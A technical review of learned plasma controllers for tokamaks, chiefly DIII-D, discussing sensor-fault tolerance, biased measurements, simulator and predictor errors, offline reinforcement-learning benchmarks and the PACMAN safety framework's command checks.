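A controller trained in simulation is normally designed for a full set of working sensors, which a real tokamak rarely has. In *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein (2026) considers instruments and actuators likely to fail in pilot power plants because of the intense neutron radiation. The DIII-D tokamak has no such radiation, yet 33 of the 114 magnetic sensors read by one recent learned controller were out of use. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained this controller to cope with whichever sensors are missing.

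### One policy for many failure patterns

The policy reads 71 magnetic probes, 43 flux loops, 20 coil currents and the plasma current, plus 11 numbers that describe the desired shape. It commands the power supplies of DIII-D's shaping coils. The team trained it in the simulator NSFsim on 120 shapes from past discharges, changing the target shape every quarter of a second.

At the start of each simulated discharge, the training program switches off each probe and loop with 30% probability and leaves those sensors off until the discharge ends. The policy receives a sensor's average in place of its missing readings, with nothing to mark it as a substitute. The program also multiplies the remaining signals by 1/0.7 to keep the total input about as strong as before.

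The 114 sensors can fail in 2¹¹⁴ patterns, and training covers only a tiny fraction of them. One policy can still handle many patterns because the sensors' measurements overlap. When the plasma moves, the readings of many neighbouring sensors change together. A policy that relied on a single sensor would do badly in the 30% of training discharges without it, so training favours policies that use many sensors.

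The team trained policies with four masking rates and tested them in NSFsim on all 120 shapes, with the 33 faulty DIII-D sensors switched off. The shape error is the average miss at eight points on the plasma's boundary, including the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself.

| Masking in training | Sensors off in about 95% of training discharges | Mean shape error | Spread of X-point errors (standard deviation) |
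|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–18 | 5.4 cm | – |
| 30% | 24–44 | 4.1 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 50% | 46–68 | 3.9 cm | 15.4 cm |
| 70% | 70–90 | – | 18.2 cm |
| Exactly the 33 faulty sensors | 33 | 3.4 cm | – |

The policy trained with 30% masking had a mean shape error within 0.7 cm of that of the policy trained for this exact set of faults. With 50% masking, the mean error was slightly lower, but on some shapes the policy lost the X-point and the plasma rested against the wall. The mean does not show these failures because the policy controlled most shapes well.

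Sorokin and colleagues did not isolate the cause. With half the sensors missing, different plasma shapes can produce nearly the same readings on the rest, so the best response in training is a compromise that may not suit unusual shapes. The test may also have left too many sensors working, since this policy had almost always trained with at least 46 switched off. In a separate test, the policies trained with 50% and 70% masking did best with some of the working sensors removed, which supports the second explanation.

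Another result in the same paper casts doubt on how much masking helped. To test other parts of the design, the team trained a policy without masking and ran it with the same 33 sensors off. Its mean shape error was 4.0 cm and its mean X-point error was 2.5 cm, slightly better than the 4.1 and 2.6 cm with 30% masking. If the paper describes this test correctly, masking brought no measurable benefit for these faults. The poor result with 10% masking could then be due to chance, because the team trained only one policy per setting.

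Which sensors fail also matters. With 58 sensors left, the policy trained with 30% masking had a shape error of 5.7 cm when the team kept the most influential sensors and 8.1 cm when it kept a random selection. The most influential sensors lie close to the boundary points and along the inner wall. A fault in shared electronics could disable ten neighbouring sensors at once, but random masking rarely produces that case, because the chance of masking ten particular sensors together is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

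On DIII-D, the team inspected the sensors before each discharge and kept the same ones off throughout. The policy therefore depends on someone finding the faults. The experiments did not test how the policy responds when a sensor fails during a discharge or keeps supplying a believable but wrong value.

Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach for actuators in *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D*, where the controller is explicitly notified of faults. Their program, ECHO, controls the microwave sources that heat the plasma. A neural network calculates where each source would deposit its heat at various mirror angles, and a search then finds the angles and powers that best match the desired heating profile. When a source fails, the next search leaves it out. ECHO can therefore handle failures without being trained on them, provided the hardware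 reports them.

### The X-point error on DIII-D

Sorokin and colleagues ran the policy in two DIII-D discharges and repeated the same tasks in GSevolve, a second simulator. The policy held one shape in discharge 205576. In discharge 205580, it held the plasma 2.5 cm closer to the centre of the ring and then moved the X-point inwards by 5 cm. The table gives the errors in centimetres, along with those of DIII-D's conventional isoflux controller in GSevolve.

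| Task | Error | Policy in NSFsim | Policy in GSevolve | Policy on DIII-D | Isoflux in GSevolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205576 | Shape | 4.02 | 4.50 | 3.41 | 1.87 |
| 205576 | X-point | 1.03 | 2.76 | 6.91 | 1.04 |
| 205580, before the move | Shape | 4.19 | 3.42 | 2.58 | 2.73 |
| 205580, before the move | X-point | 1.47 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 1.42 |
| 205580, after the move | Shape | 5.59 | 3.73 | 3.16 | 2.65 |
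| 205580, after the move | X-point | 2.08 | 2.63 | 4.15 | 2.76 |

In GSevolve, isoflux had a smaller shape error than the policy in all three tasks. Sorokin and colleagues note that engineers had tuned isoflux for these conditions, and they consider the policy's main advantage to be its tolerance of missing sensors. But they report no test of isoflux with sensors missing, and no matched isoflux discharge on DIII-D.

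In discharge 205576, the X-point error rose from 1.03 cm in the training simulator, NSFsim, to 6.91 cm on DIII-D. The average error at the other seven boundary points fell from 4.4 cm to 2.9 cm. The problem was therefore local, and the plasma kept its X-point throughout.

The team suggests a constant offset in DIII-D's raw magnetic readings as a possible explanation. Engineers have calibrated the conventional reconstruction to compensate for such an offset, so isoflux would be unaffected. The learned policy reads the raw signals, so it would receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. The random noise added in training would not have prepared it for this, because that noise averages out over many readings, while an offset shifts every reading the same way.

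Isoflux has some further protection because it compares the magnetic flux at different points. If the whole flux map is too high by c, the error cancels:

(ψ₁ + c) − (ψ₂ + c) = ψ₁ − ψ₂.

*Validation of NSFsim as a Grad-Shafranov Equilibrium Solver at DIII-D* (Clark, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2024) reports that an error of about 1 weber in the flux in GSevolve cancelled and did not harm shape control. An offset in a single sensor does not cancel this way, so the reconstruction has to absorb it by fitting all the sensors together.

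Discharge 205580 weakens the offset explanation. It was otherwise matched to 205576, and any constant offset should have been present in both, yet the X-point error before the move was only 2.80 cm. The offset would have to matter much more for one target than for another only 2.5 cm away. A neural network can be that sensitive to its target, but the team has not shown that this one is.

The cause could instead be current near the plasma's edge. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, blamed it for the 4 cm vertical X-point error of their earlier policy.

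The new policy also outputs an estimate of how far each boundary point is from its target, which could help decide between these explanations. If this output showed the X-point on target when the real one was 7 cm away, the policy had misinterpreted the sensor data. If it showed the 7 cm error, the policy had detected the problem but failed to correct it. The team compared this output with the conventional reconstruction and found an average difference of only 1.43 cm in discharge 205576. But that figure averages all eight points and measures the distance to the nearest part of the boundary, so an error in the X-point estimate along the boundary would barely affect it.

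### Agreement between simulators

Running a policy in a second simulator before an experiment is a useful check, because a policy can learn to exploit the quirks of the simulator it was trained in. Tests in GSevolve showed that NSFsim's results for the X-point were too optimistic. They also ranked the three tasks in the same order as DIII-D, with 205576 the worst. But the errors in GSevolve were all between 2.5 and 2.8 cm, while those on DIII-D ranged from 2.8 to 6.9 cm, so the tests gave little indication of how large the worst error would be.

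Comparing two simulators reveals how their errors differ but not the errors they share, so they can agree and both be wrong. NSFsim and GSevolve, for example, solve the same equation for the balance of forces in the plasma. Both also calculate what correctly calibrated sensors would read, so neither would include a sensor offset that nobody had measured.

Comparing simulations with real discharges can reveal shared errors, but only under the conditions tested. Clark and colleagues compared NSFsim with DIII-D data for five plasma shapes and found it about as accurate as GSevolve. They chose low-pressure plasmas to limit the effect of errors in heat transport, and they left out sensors that DIII-D's operators had already switched off as faulty. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of NSFsim's accuracy for high-pressure plasmas.

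### When a policy follows a wrong reading

In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained one policy to control a simulated ITER-sized plasma's stored energy and its safety factor near the edge. Every half second, the policy adjusts the plasma current, the beam heating and the elongation. During training, the plasma's properties and the actuators' effects drifted at random, but the measurements were exact. After training, the researchers added a constant error to a measurement.

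In the bias test, Choi and colleagues set targets of 270 megajoules for stored energy and 3.3 for the safety factor. Halfway through a 200-second run, they added a fixed error to the energy reading. The policy changed the heating and elongation until the reading was close to 270 megajoules again. The team reports the final error in the reading, and subtracting the added error from the reading gives the true energy.

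| Error added to the reading | Final reading | True stored energy | True energy relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 272 MJ | 272 MJ | +1% |
| −50 MJ | 268 MJ | 318 MJ | +18% |
| −25 MJ | 271 MJ | 296 MJ | +10% |
| +25 MJ | 273 MJ | 248 MJ | −8% |
| +50 MJ | 273 MJ | 223 MJ | −17% |

The team counts a target as met if the error is at most 5%. All five runs met both targets according to the sensor readings, but the four runs with a biased sensor failed when judged by the true energy. The test served its purpose, which was to show that the policy responds to measurements instead of replaying memorised commands, but it does not show that the policy tolerates a biased sensor.

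The simplified controller from the earlier example of a displaced plasma shows why. With a correction of strength K and a plasma response g, it multiplies the measured error by 1 − gK at each step. Here that error is T − m, where T is the target and m = y + b is the reading, the sum of the true energy y and a constant sensor error b. If gK is between 0 and 2, the measured error shrinks towards zero, so the reading settles at T and the true energy at T − b. Better control only makes the plasma follow the sensor error more closely. The integral term that Xing and colleagues added to their policy on EXL-50U has the same limit because it acts on the measured position. It can remove a persistent error caused by a wrong model, but not one caused by a wrong sensor.

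A reading that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. With an error of −50 megajoules, the policy heated the plasma to 48 megajoules above its target, and a disruption would also release that extra energy.

### When the plasma responds differently

Choi and colleagues also changed the simulated plasma without retraining the policy. They replaced the model of how heat leaks out with two others, one based on critical temperature gradients and one a neural network that imitates a turbulence code. At the same time, they changed the density, the conditions near the plasma's edge and the share of beam power the plasma absorbs. That share rose from 40% in training to 85% or 100% in the tests, so the same beam command delivered more than twice as much heat.

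| Heat-transport model | Typical error inside the training targets | Typical error outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 3.2% | – |
| Critical gradients | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Neural network | 4.1% | 5.4% |

The errors are root-mean-square values over both controlled quantities. With the training model, the policy met both targets in 85 of 100 cases. In 12 of the 15 failures, the beams were already at maximum power, so the policy could not add more heating. Choi and colleagues give no success rates for the other two models, inside or outside the training targets. Many cases could still fail at a typical error of about 5%, since 15% failed with the training model at 3.2%.

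The simplified controller also explains why the policy coped with such a large change in heating. A different g changes how fast the gap closes, but the reading still settles at T as long as gK stays between 0 and 2. The policy similarly adjusts its previous commands in small steps, so it mainly needs to have learned in which direction each actuator moves the plasma. A conventional feedback controller might therefore do as well, but the study does not include one.

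The results come from a single training run and have not yet been tested on a real tokamak. All three versions of the simulation use the same heat equations, the same equilibrium code and the same type of formula for the plasma's edge, so they can share errors, as NSFsim and GSevolve can. The simulated current and elongation follow the policy's commands without any model of the coils, and the simulation does not include tearing modes.

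### Which differences can randomised training cover?

Randomised training works best for differences that engineers can identify in advance and simulate over a realistic range. Subbotin and colleagues describe that range as the domain in which a controller should be reliable. It can include missing sensors, if engineers know which ones to switch off and about as many were missing in training. It can also include changes in plasma pressure. It doesn't include differences whose causes nobody thought to vary, perhaps including the current at the plasma's edge.

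Training with random noise does not prepare a controller for constant errors. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control how fast different parts of the DIII-D plasma rotate. They used smooth profiles calculated after past discharges and added random noise with an average of zero. The policy followed its targets well in simulation. On DIII-D, where it received rougher live estimates, the rotation responded to changes in the target but stayed consistently off it. The team attributes this error mainly to the difference between the smooth profiles and the live estimates.

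If engineers have records of both the smooth profiles and the live estimates, they can include the difference in training. In a follow-up paper, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), Sonker, Hu and colleagues used about 5,000 discharges to train a network that converts smooth profiles into imitations of the live estimates. Policies trained with these imitations did much better in simulations with live-style inputs, where the total penalty for rotation errors fell by about 60%. But the same network produced the inputs for both training and testing, so the improvement depends on its imitations being accurate.

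The follow-up policies ran in one DIII-D discharge each. The rotation missed its target by an average of 19 kilometres a second, or 13% of the average target, and was too high by 10 kilometres a second on average. The electron temperature was too high by 40% of its average target, although it was already rising sharply when the policy took over. These results do not show how much the converter helped, because there was no matched discharge for a policy trained without it. A new tokamak would also have no archive to train a converter on.

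Some errors remain ambiguous even if engineers include them in training. Suppose a simulator predicts a stored energy f for the present actuator settings. The true energy is f + d, where d is the simulator's error, and the reading is f + d + b. From the reading and the prediction, a policy can work out only the sum d + b. If d and b are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_d and σ_b, the best estimate of the true energy is

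f + w(d + b), with w = σ_d² / (σ_d² + σ_b²).

Choi and colleagues varied the plasma but kept the measurements exact, which corresponds to σ_b = 0 and w = 1. Trusting the reading completely was therefore the right strategy in training, and that trust explains both the good results with a changed plasma and the failures with a biased sensor. If both kinds of error were equally likely, w would be ½. A reading 50 megajoules above the prediction would then make the estimate wrong by 25 megajoules, whether the whole discrepancy came from the sensor or the simulator. A second, independent energy measurement would help distinguish the two causes, because a real change in the plasma affects both readings, while a fault in one sensor makes them disagree.

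## What happens when a controller acts on a learned prediction?

A controller that acts on a biased prediction can steer the plasma to the wrong state, as it would with a biased sensor. A predictor learns from discharges run by earlier operators and controllers, so a new controller that acts on its output can take the plasma into states that are rare in the predictor's training data. The controller then causes a distribution shift, even if the machine stays the same.

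The records also mix the effects of an action with the operators' reasons for taking it. Suppose operators usually cut the heating power when a plasma looks unstable. Many low-power plasmas in the archive will therefore have ended badly, and a predictor may learn that low power is dangerous. This does no harm in an alarm, because low power was a sign of trouble when those operators ran the machine. But a controller that acted on the prediction would raise the power in an unstable plasma.

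### How an optimiser finds the predictor's errors

Imagine a controller that chooses the highest plasma pressure at which the predicted risk of an instability is below 50%. It has four settings, with invented numbers:

| Beam power | Pressure (relative units) | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 MW | 1.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 MW | 2.0 | 25% | 35% |
| 8 MW | 2.2 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 MW | 2.4 | 70% | 40% |

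The predictor's errors average zero. Given the true risks, the controller would choose 8 megawatts. Using the predictions, it chooses 10, where the true risk is 70%, because that is the one setting whose risk the predictor underestimates. The three overestimates could at worst lead to somewhat lower pressure. Large errors are also most likely at settings that operators rarely tried.

The more settings a controller searches, the more the lowest predicted risk tends to understate the true risk. Suppose every setting has a true risk of 20%, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest prediction averages about 12% among ten settings and about 7.5% among a hundred.

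A policy can do well in a learned simulator by exploiting the simulator's errors, then fail on the machine. Sonker and colleagues, who trained the rotation controller for DIII-D, call this model exploitation. To reduce it, they trained 25 models on different samples of the records and drew one at random for each simulated discharge, so that a policy that exploits an error in one model does badly in the others. This does not protect against errors that all 25 models share, such as errors about actions no operator ever tried.

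### A reward that trades pressure against instability

In the best-known experiment of this kind, run on the DIII-D tokamak, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to keep the pressure high without setting off a tearing mode, as reported in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*. *Machine Learning-Based Real-time Plasma Control of DIII-D*, by Fu, Kolemen and colleagues, describes earlier trials on the same tokamak, in 2018, which used a learned score called "tearability", the likelihood that a tearing mode will occur. In one set-up, the control system varied the beam power to keep the score below a threshold. In another, it turned on microwave heating when the score crossed the threshold. A separate disruption score triggered a controlled ramp-down.

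The 2018 score rated the plasma's present state using single-valued measurements. Seo and colleagues use a neural network that also takes profiles and the planned actuator settings as inputs. The team used magnetic measurements to label moments in past discharges as stable or unstable. From these records, the network learned to predict the plasma's tearability T and normalised pressure β 25 milliseconds ahead. T lies between 0 and 1, and β scales the plasma's pressure by its magnetic field, current and size.

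The reward combines the two predictions:

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where k is a threshold that the team chose before training. With k = 0.5 and β = 2.2, a tearability of 0.49 earns 2.2, while 0.51 earns −0.01. The policy therefore learns to stay below the threshold first and raise the pressure second. It earns nothing extra for a safety margin, because a tearability of 0.1 scores no better than 0.49 at the same pressure.

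The policy observes five profiles (electron density, electron temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure) at 33 points each. It sets the total beam power and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half, and conventional controllers carry out these commands. To imitate ITER's planned plasmas, the team held the safety factor near the edge at about 3 and limited the beams' torque to 1 newton-metre. Tearing modes are especially dangerous in these conditions because they form close to the wall and lock easily in a slowly rotating plasma.

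Each training step began with a plasma picked at random from the records. The policy chose settings, the network predicted the result, and the reward function scored it. Starting from real plasmas kept the network near its training data. But the next step started from another recorded plasma instead of the one the network had just predicted, so the policy never trained on a series of its own decisions. On DIII-D, each decision determines the plasma that the next one starts from. After the experiment, the team checked that the controlled plasmas' inputs lay within the range of the training data, although comparing ranges can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

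### What happened on DIII-D

The table lists the discharges that Seo and colleagues describe. They ran the conventional ones first.

| Discharge | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, normalised pressure of 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, normalised pressure of 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
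| 193280 | Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the flat-top |
| 193281 | Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end of the flat-top |
| 193282 | Learned, with 1.8 MW of added microwave heating | Current control failed at 3.1 s; later disruption |

Two of the four discharges under learned control disrupted. Discharge 193282 lost current control, which the team attributes to a fault unrelated to the policy. Tearability jumped above the threshold when the current changed. The policy brought it back down, but the plasma later disrupted because its current was too low.

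In discharge 193277, the most cautious policy failed. It kept the tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds, often by reducing the beams to their minimum power. The network forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but by then the policy could not reduce the power any further. Engineers had set the minimum to keep the plasma in its high-confinement regime but had not included it in training, so the policy had learned to rely on power reductions that the machine did not allow. The policy with k = 0.7 raised the pressure faster at first, then kept the tearability at about 0.7. Seo and colleagues conclude that an intermediate threshold works best, but a single discharge per threshold is weak evidence.

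Discharge 193280 accumulated more pressure over time than the stable conventional discharge and avoided the disruption of the unstable one. However, the conventional controller held a fixed pressure and did not react to tearability. The comparison therefore supports reacting to tearability, but it does not show that reinforcement learning does so better than a simple rule. The nearest test of a simple rule is a discharge from the earlier tearability trials, which ran at a safety factor (q) of about 4. Fusion gain is roughly proportional to β/q², so lowering q from 4 to 3 raises it by 78% at the same β. The learned controller thus worked in harder and more useful conditions, but the two controllers were not tested under the same plasma conditions.

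Some of the evidence also comes from the network that trained the policy. After the experiment, the team calculated that the tearability in discharge 193280 had stayed just below 0.5. In a test on 1,000 recorded plasmas, the policy lowered the predicted tearability in 98.6% of unstable cases and raised the predicted pressure in 90.7% of stable ones. These results confirm that the policy learned to earn its reward, but they would look just as good if it were exploiting the network's errors. The magnetic measurements are independent evidence. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that these measurements show no tearing mode in the controlled discharge.

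Measurement errors matter more because the policy operates close to its threshold. In Seo and colleagues' sensitivity test, a 10% change in the measured density changed the tearability by about 20% on average.

### A survival model with fixed rules

A later DIII-D controller uses machine learning only for the prediction. It acts through microwaves, which can drive current at the surface where q = 2. The most disruptive tearing modes form there, and the microwaves replace current that the plasma loses inside the magnetic islands. Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues argue in *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* that aiming the microwaves at this surface all the time takes more power than necessary. The same microwave sources are also used to drive current over a broad region away from the plasma's centre.

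A survival model estimates the probability of a tearing mode within a chosen time, and fixed rules determine how many sources to redirect. In *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, one source moves to the q = 2 surface when the probability exceeds 10%, a second when it exceeds 20%, and so on. A filter smooths the probability so that one bad measurement does not redirect a source. Low thresholds suit this mild response because a false alarm does little harm.

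This design leaves less room for exploitation because no optimiser searches for the commands with the lowest predicted risk. The model also does not receive the angles of the mirrors that aim the microwaves, so redirecting a source can lower the predicted risk only by changing the measured plasma. In Seo and colleagues' design, a command could lower the predicted tearability directly, even if the real plasma would not respond that way.

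Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained the survival model on 6,050 DIII-D discharges, of which 1,476 had tearing modes. Its AUC was 0.85. With an alarm threshold of 20%, most correct warnings came more than 500 milliseconds before the tearing mode, a figure Rothstein repeated in May 2026. Redirecting the microwaves and changing the plasma takes about 200 milliseconds. The team measured warning times strictly, from the last time the probability crossed the threshold, and counted a warning of less than 100 milliseconds as a miss. This happened with only 21 of the 1,476 tearing modes.

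The team then ran 11 discharges on DIII-D, and the paper describes the outcomes of ten:

| Discharges | Conditions | Predicted | Tearing mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199597–199599 | Unstable, including the uncontrolled reference | Yes | Yes |
| 199600–199601 | Extra microwave power | No | No |
| 199602–199603 | Lower plasma current | No | Yes |
| 199605–199607 | As in the reference, with sources redirected | Yes | No |

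In both missed cases, a different instability, with three cycles around the ring, triggered the tearing mode. The team had left magnetic fluctuations out of the model's inputs because it had used them to label the training data, and a model could have scored well by relying on them. This choice also hid the instability that caused the misses.

Farre-Kaga and colleagues report a success rate of 82% (9 of 11 discharges). With so few discharges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 98%. The rate also includes the three controlled discharges as correct predictions, although no tearing mode occurred in them.

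### Alarms that hide their own outcomes

As with HL-3's archive, nobody can check an alarm against the outcome once the controller's response has changed the discharge. Suppose a predictor raises an alarm in 30 discharges, 20 of which would have developed a tearing mode, and the controller prevents 15 of those. The archive then contains 30 alarms and 5 tearing modes. The predictor's true precision is 67%, but an analyst would calculate 17% by counting every discharge without a tearing mode as a false alarm, or 100% by counting each as a prevented tearing mode.

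The error grows if engineers retrain the predictor on these records. The retrained model learns that such plasmas have a 17% risk, when their risk without intervention is 67%. It may then stop raising the alarm, which would let the tearing modes return. The alarm should estimate P(y | x, no action), but the records reflect P(y | x, action). Adding the controller's action as an input does not fix this if the controller always acts on high-risk plasmas, because the records then contain no examples of such plasmas without intervention.

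We cannot reliably tell from the physics which alarms were false, because a plasma can survive a serious instability. *Implementation of AI/Deep Learning Disruption Predictor into a Plasma Control System* (2022) notes that many DIII-D discharges developed large or even locked tearing modes without disrupting. A controller that intervened in one of these discharges could get credit for preventing a disruption that would not have happened.

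If engineers run the predictor without acting on its output, as JET's operators did with APODIS in 2011, its predictions don't affect the outcomes. But such a trial covers only the plasmas that the existing controllers produce, so it gives no information about the states the new controller would take the machine into.

Engineers can cover those states by switching the controller on and withholding its response to a random share of alarms, say one in ten. The withheld cases show how often an alarm is right, and in retraining, each can count ten times to represent the alarms that led to action. A precise estimate requires many withheld cases. If 7 of 10 withheld alarms were followed by a tearing mode, the 95% confidence interval for the alarm's precision would run from 35% to 93%. Withholding a response is also risky, but engineers can limit the risk by withholding only the early, gentle response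 and leaving emergency mitigation active.

Paired discharges use the same programme with and without the controller. Farre-Kaga and colleagues come close to this with discharges 199597 and 199606, which differed only in where the microwaves drove current. The first developed a tearing mode at 2.7 seconds, about 400 milliseconds after the model predicted it, and the second developed none. Suppose all three discharges in the table's first row were uncontrolled and otherwise matched the three controlled ones. If three of these six were going to develop tearing modes regardless of control, the probability that all three would be in the uncontrolled group by chance is 1 in 20.

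That calculation assumes a random order, but the controlled discharges came last. The order matters because one experiment can alter the machine for the next, for instance by leaving impurities behind (Sonker, Capone and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*). Alternating the two kinds of discharge, or choosing between them at random each time, would guard against this.

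### Correcting the prediction after each discharge

The same paper avoids the labelling problem by choosing where the microwaves deposit their heat before the discharge and leaving them there. Each outcome then belongs to a known action. A learned model first predicts how long the plasma will run before a tearing mode appears. After each discharge, a second model corrects the prediction for setting a:

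corrected time = predicted time + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ,

where each Δ is the observed time minus the predicted time in an earlier discharge. The weights w depend mainly on how similar the earlier settings were to a. If the model predicts 3 seconds and the tearing mode comes after 1.5, Δ is −1.5 seconds, and the predictions for similar settings fall. An optimiser that picks a setting because of an overoptimistic prediction thus generates the data that correct it.

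The method adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each setting's corrected time and picks the setting with the highest total. Adding the uncertainty favours unfamiliar settings, which are informative to try. That is reasonable on DIII-D, where a tearing mode usually ruins little more than the discharge. If a failure could damage the machine, engineers would want to subtract the uncertainty instead, which favours familiar settings but leaves more of the model's errors undiscovered.

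Sonker and colleagues found stabilising settings in four of eight live experiments. They report a 117% improvement over past discharges of the same type, which implies an earlier success rate of about 23%. A method with that success rate would still succeed in at least four of eight experiments about 9% of the time.

### A benchmark for policies trained on records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on existing records. It faces the exploitation problem directly, because the policy has to improve on earlier operators without being able to test new actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RL4F, a benchmark for comparing offline methods.

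The team trained a reference model of DIII-D, made up of 25 neural networks, on about 18,000 discharges. They replayed the recorded actuator commands from 5,882 discharges in this model to produce 945,828 time steps of artificial data, and reserved 300 discharges for testing. Policies trained on the artificial data control beam power, beam torque, gas and microwave power. In each of four tasks, a policy must make one profile (rotation, density, electron temperature or pressure) follow a target.

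The 12 methods differ in how far they let a policy depart from the records. Imitation learning copies recorded commands that led towards a target. Five model-free methods estimate the long-term value of actions from the data, and most of them discourage unfamiliar actions. Six model-based methods first learn their own simulator from the data and train in it. One of these, MOPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the simulator is uncertain:

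penalised reward = r − λu,

where u is the uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. The table gives average tracking errors, which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Rotation | Density | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 17.76 | 0.860 | 0.323 | 8,775 |
| Best model-free method for each task | 13.13 | 0.828 | 0.244 | 6,017 |
| PPO (model-based, no penalty) | 9.36 | 0.733 | 0.240 | 6,333 |
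| COMBO (model-based) | 8.09 | 0.691 | 0.264 | 6,096 |
| MOPO (model-based) | 8.66 | 0.727 | 0.193 | 5,199 |
| RAMBO (model-based) | 8.03 | 1.583 | 0.655 | 5,358 |
| MOBILE (model-based) | 26.86 | 1.184 | 0.408 | 6,855 |

The best method had 20% less error than imitation for density and 40–55% less for the other profiles. Bao and colleagues attribute the large gain for rotation to the sustained corrections it needs, which cautious model-free methods discourage if operators rarely made them. For density, the records already contained enough good examples. Departing from the records did not always help. Bao and colleagues say that offline reinforcement learning beats imitation on all tasks, but the learned policy did worse in 13 of the 44 comparisons. RAMBO was the best method for rotation and the worst for density and temperature.

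The ranking also depends on the test. In Sonker and colleagues' earlier comparison for rotation control, which used three discharges, PPO came first, MOBILE third and MOPO second to last out of 13. In RL4F's rotation task, MOPO came third and MOBILE last. An engineer could not safely choose a method for the machine from either ranking alone.

RL4F tests for only some of the failures that can occur when a policy moves outside the recorded data. The reference model that produced the training data also scores the policies, so the benchmark can penalise a policy for exploiting errors in its own simulator but not for exploiting errors in the reference model. The reward also measures only the distance from the target profile, so a policy isn't penalised for reaching it through a plasma likely to develop a tearing mode. A stricter benchmark would score policies with a model trained on data from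 later campaigns than those in the policies' training data. Upgrades to DIII-D have changed how it responds to commands, so a policy that relied on outdated behaviour would lose points before it was run on the machine.

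## What stops a learned controller from damaging the machine?

A bad command from a learned controller has to pass through other software and hardware before it affects the plasma. On DIII-D, the first checks are in PACMAN, the framework for running learned programs. Its developers released a preprint in November 2025, and *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (Nuclear News, 2026) covers the version published in *Nuclear Fusion*.

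### One command's path through PACMAN

One of the policies that PACMAN has run on DIII-D sets the plasma's heating. It is meant to make the normalised pressure follow a target and to create an internal transport barrier, a layer inside the plasma that heat crosses unusually slowly. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning in the RAPTOR simulator, and it issues new commands every 50 milliseconds.

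Each cycle starts in the input block, which collects the latest safety factor and electron temperature profiles and the present heating powers. The block checks for obvious faults, such as an equilibrium reconstruction that did not converge, a zero or negative temperature, or a reading that is too old. If a required input fails, the model does not run and the controller issues no command.

If the inputs pass, a neural network assesses the transport barrier and selects one of three policy networks. The selected network outputs three power requests, one for the beams aimed at the plasma's centre, one for the beams aimed off-centre and one for the microwaves. The networks take about 0.8 milliseconds to run. The controller block then divides the requested beam power among the individual beams.

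The output block checks whether another controller has sent a conflicting command to the same actuator. If so, it sends neither command and informs the operators. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes this stage as resolving conflicts, but for now it only withholds the commands. Next, the block applies fixed minimum and maximum values. If the maximum were 12 megawatts, for example, a request for 15 would become 12. A mid-level program can still refuse the request before it reaches the hardware. PACMAN repeats many of the limits set at lower control levels, so if someone sets a limit wrongly in one place, the correct limit may still apply in another.

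*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* presents the pressure policy as an example of full machine-learning control, because the networks alone determine the heating within the limits. It shows the signals from discharge 204975 but leaves the detailed results to another publication. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that the framework works than that the policy controls pressure well.

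The input checks detect broken readings more easily than plausible but wrong ones. Sorokin and colleagues suspect a constant offset in DIII-D's magnetic readings. Readings with such an offset could pass all of these checks, because they can still be recent, positive and consistent with a converged reconstruction.

### When sending no command is dangerous

PACMAN's developers withhold commands as a precaution, but concede that "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". A simple model of the plasma's stored energy W shows how. If P is the heating power and τ is the time that heat stays in the plasma,

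dW/dt = P − W/τ.

Suppose τ is 0.1 seconds and the plasma becomes unstable when its energy exceeds 1.1 megajoules. A controller heats the plasma with 12 megawatts to reach a target of 1.0 megajoule quickly. It plans to cut the power to 10 megawatts at that point, which would hold the energy there. As the plasma reaches the target, a temperature reading fails its check, and the controller sends no command. The table compares four possible responses, using invented numbers.

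| Response | What happens to the stored energy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value, 12 MW | Passes 1.1 MJ after 69 ms | Safe only if the fault is brief |
| Switch off the heating | Halves in 69 ms | The sudden change can disturb the plasma's position |
| Let a conventional controller take over after 20 ms and set 10 MW | Peaks at 1.04 MJ, then returns to 1.0 | Needs a working measurement and a smooth hand-over |
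| Lower the power by 20 MW per second | Peaks at 1.06 MJ, then falls | Ends the discharge |

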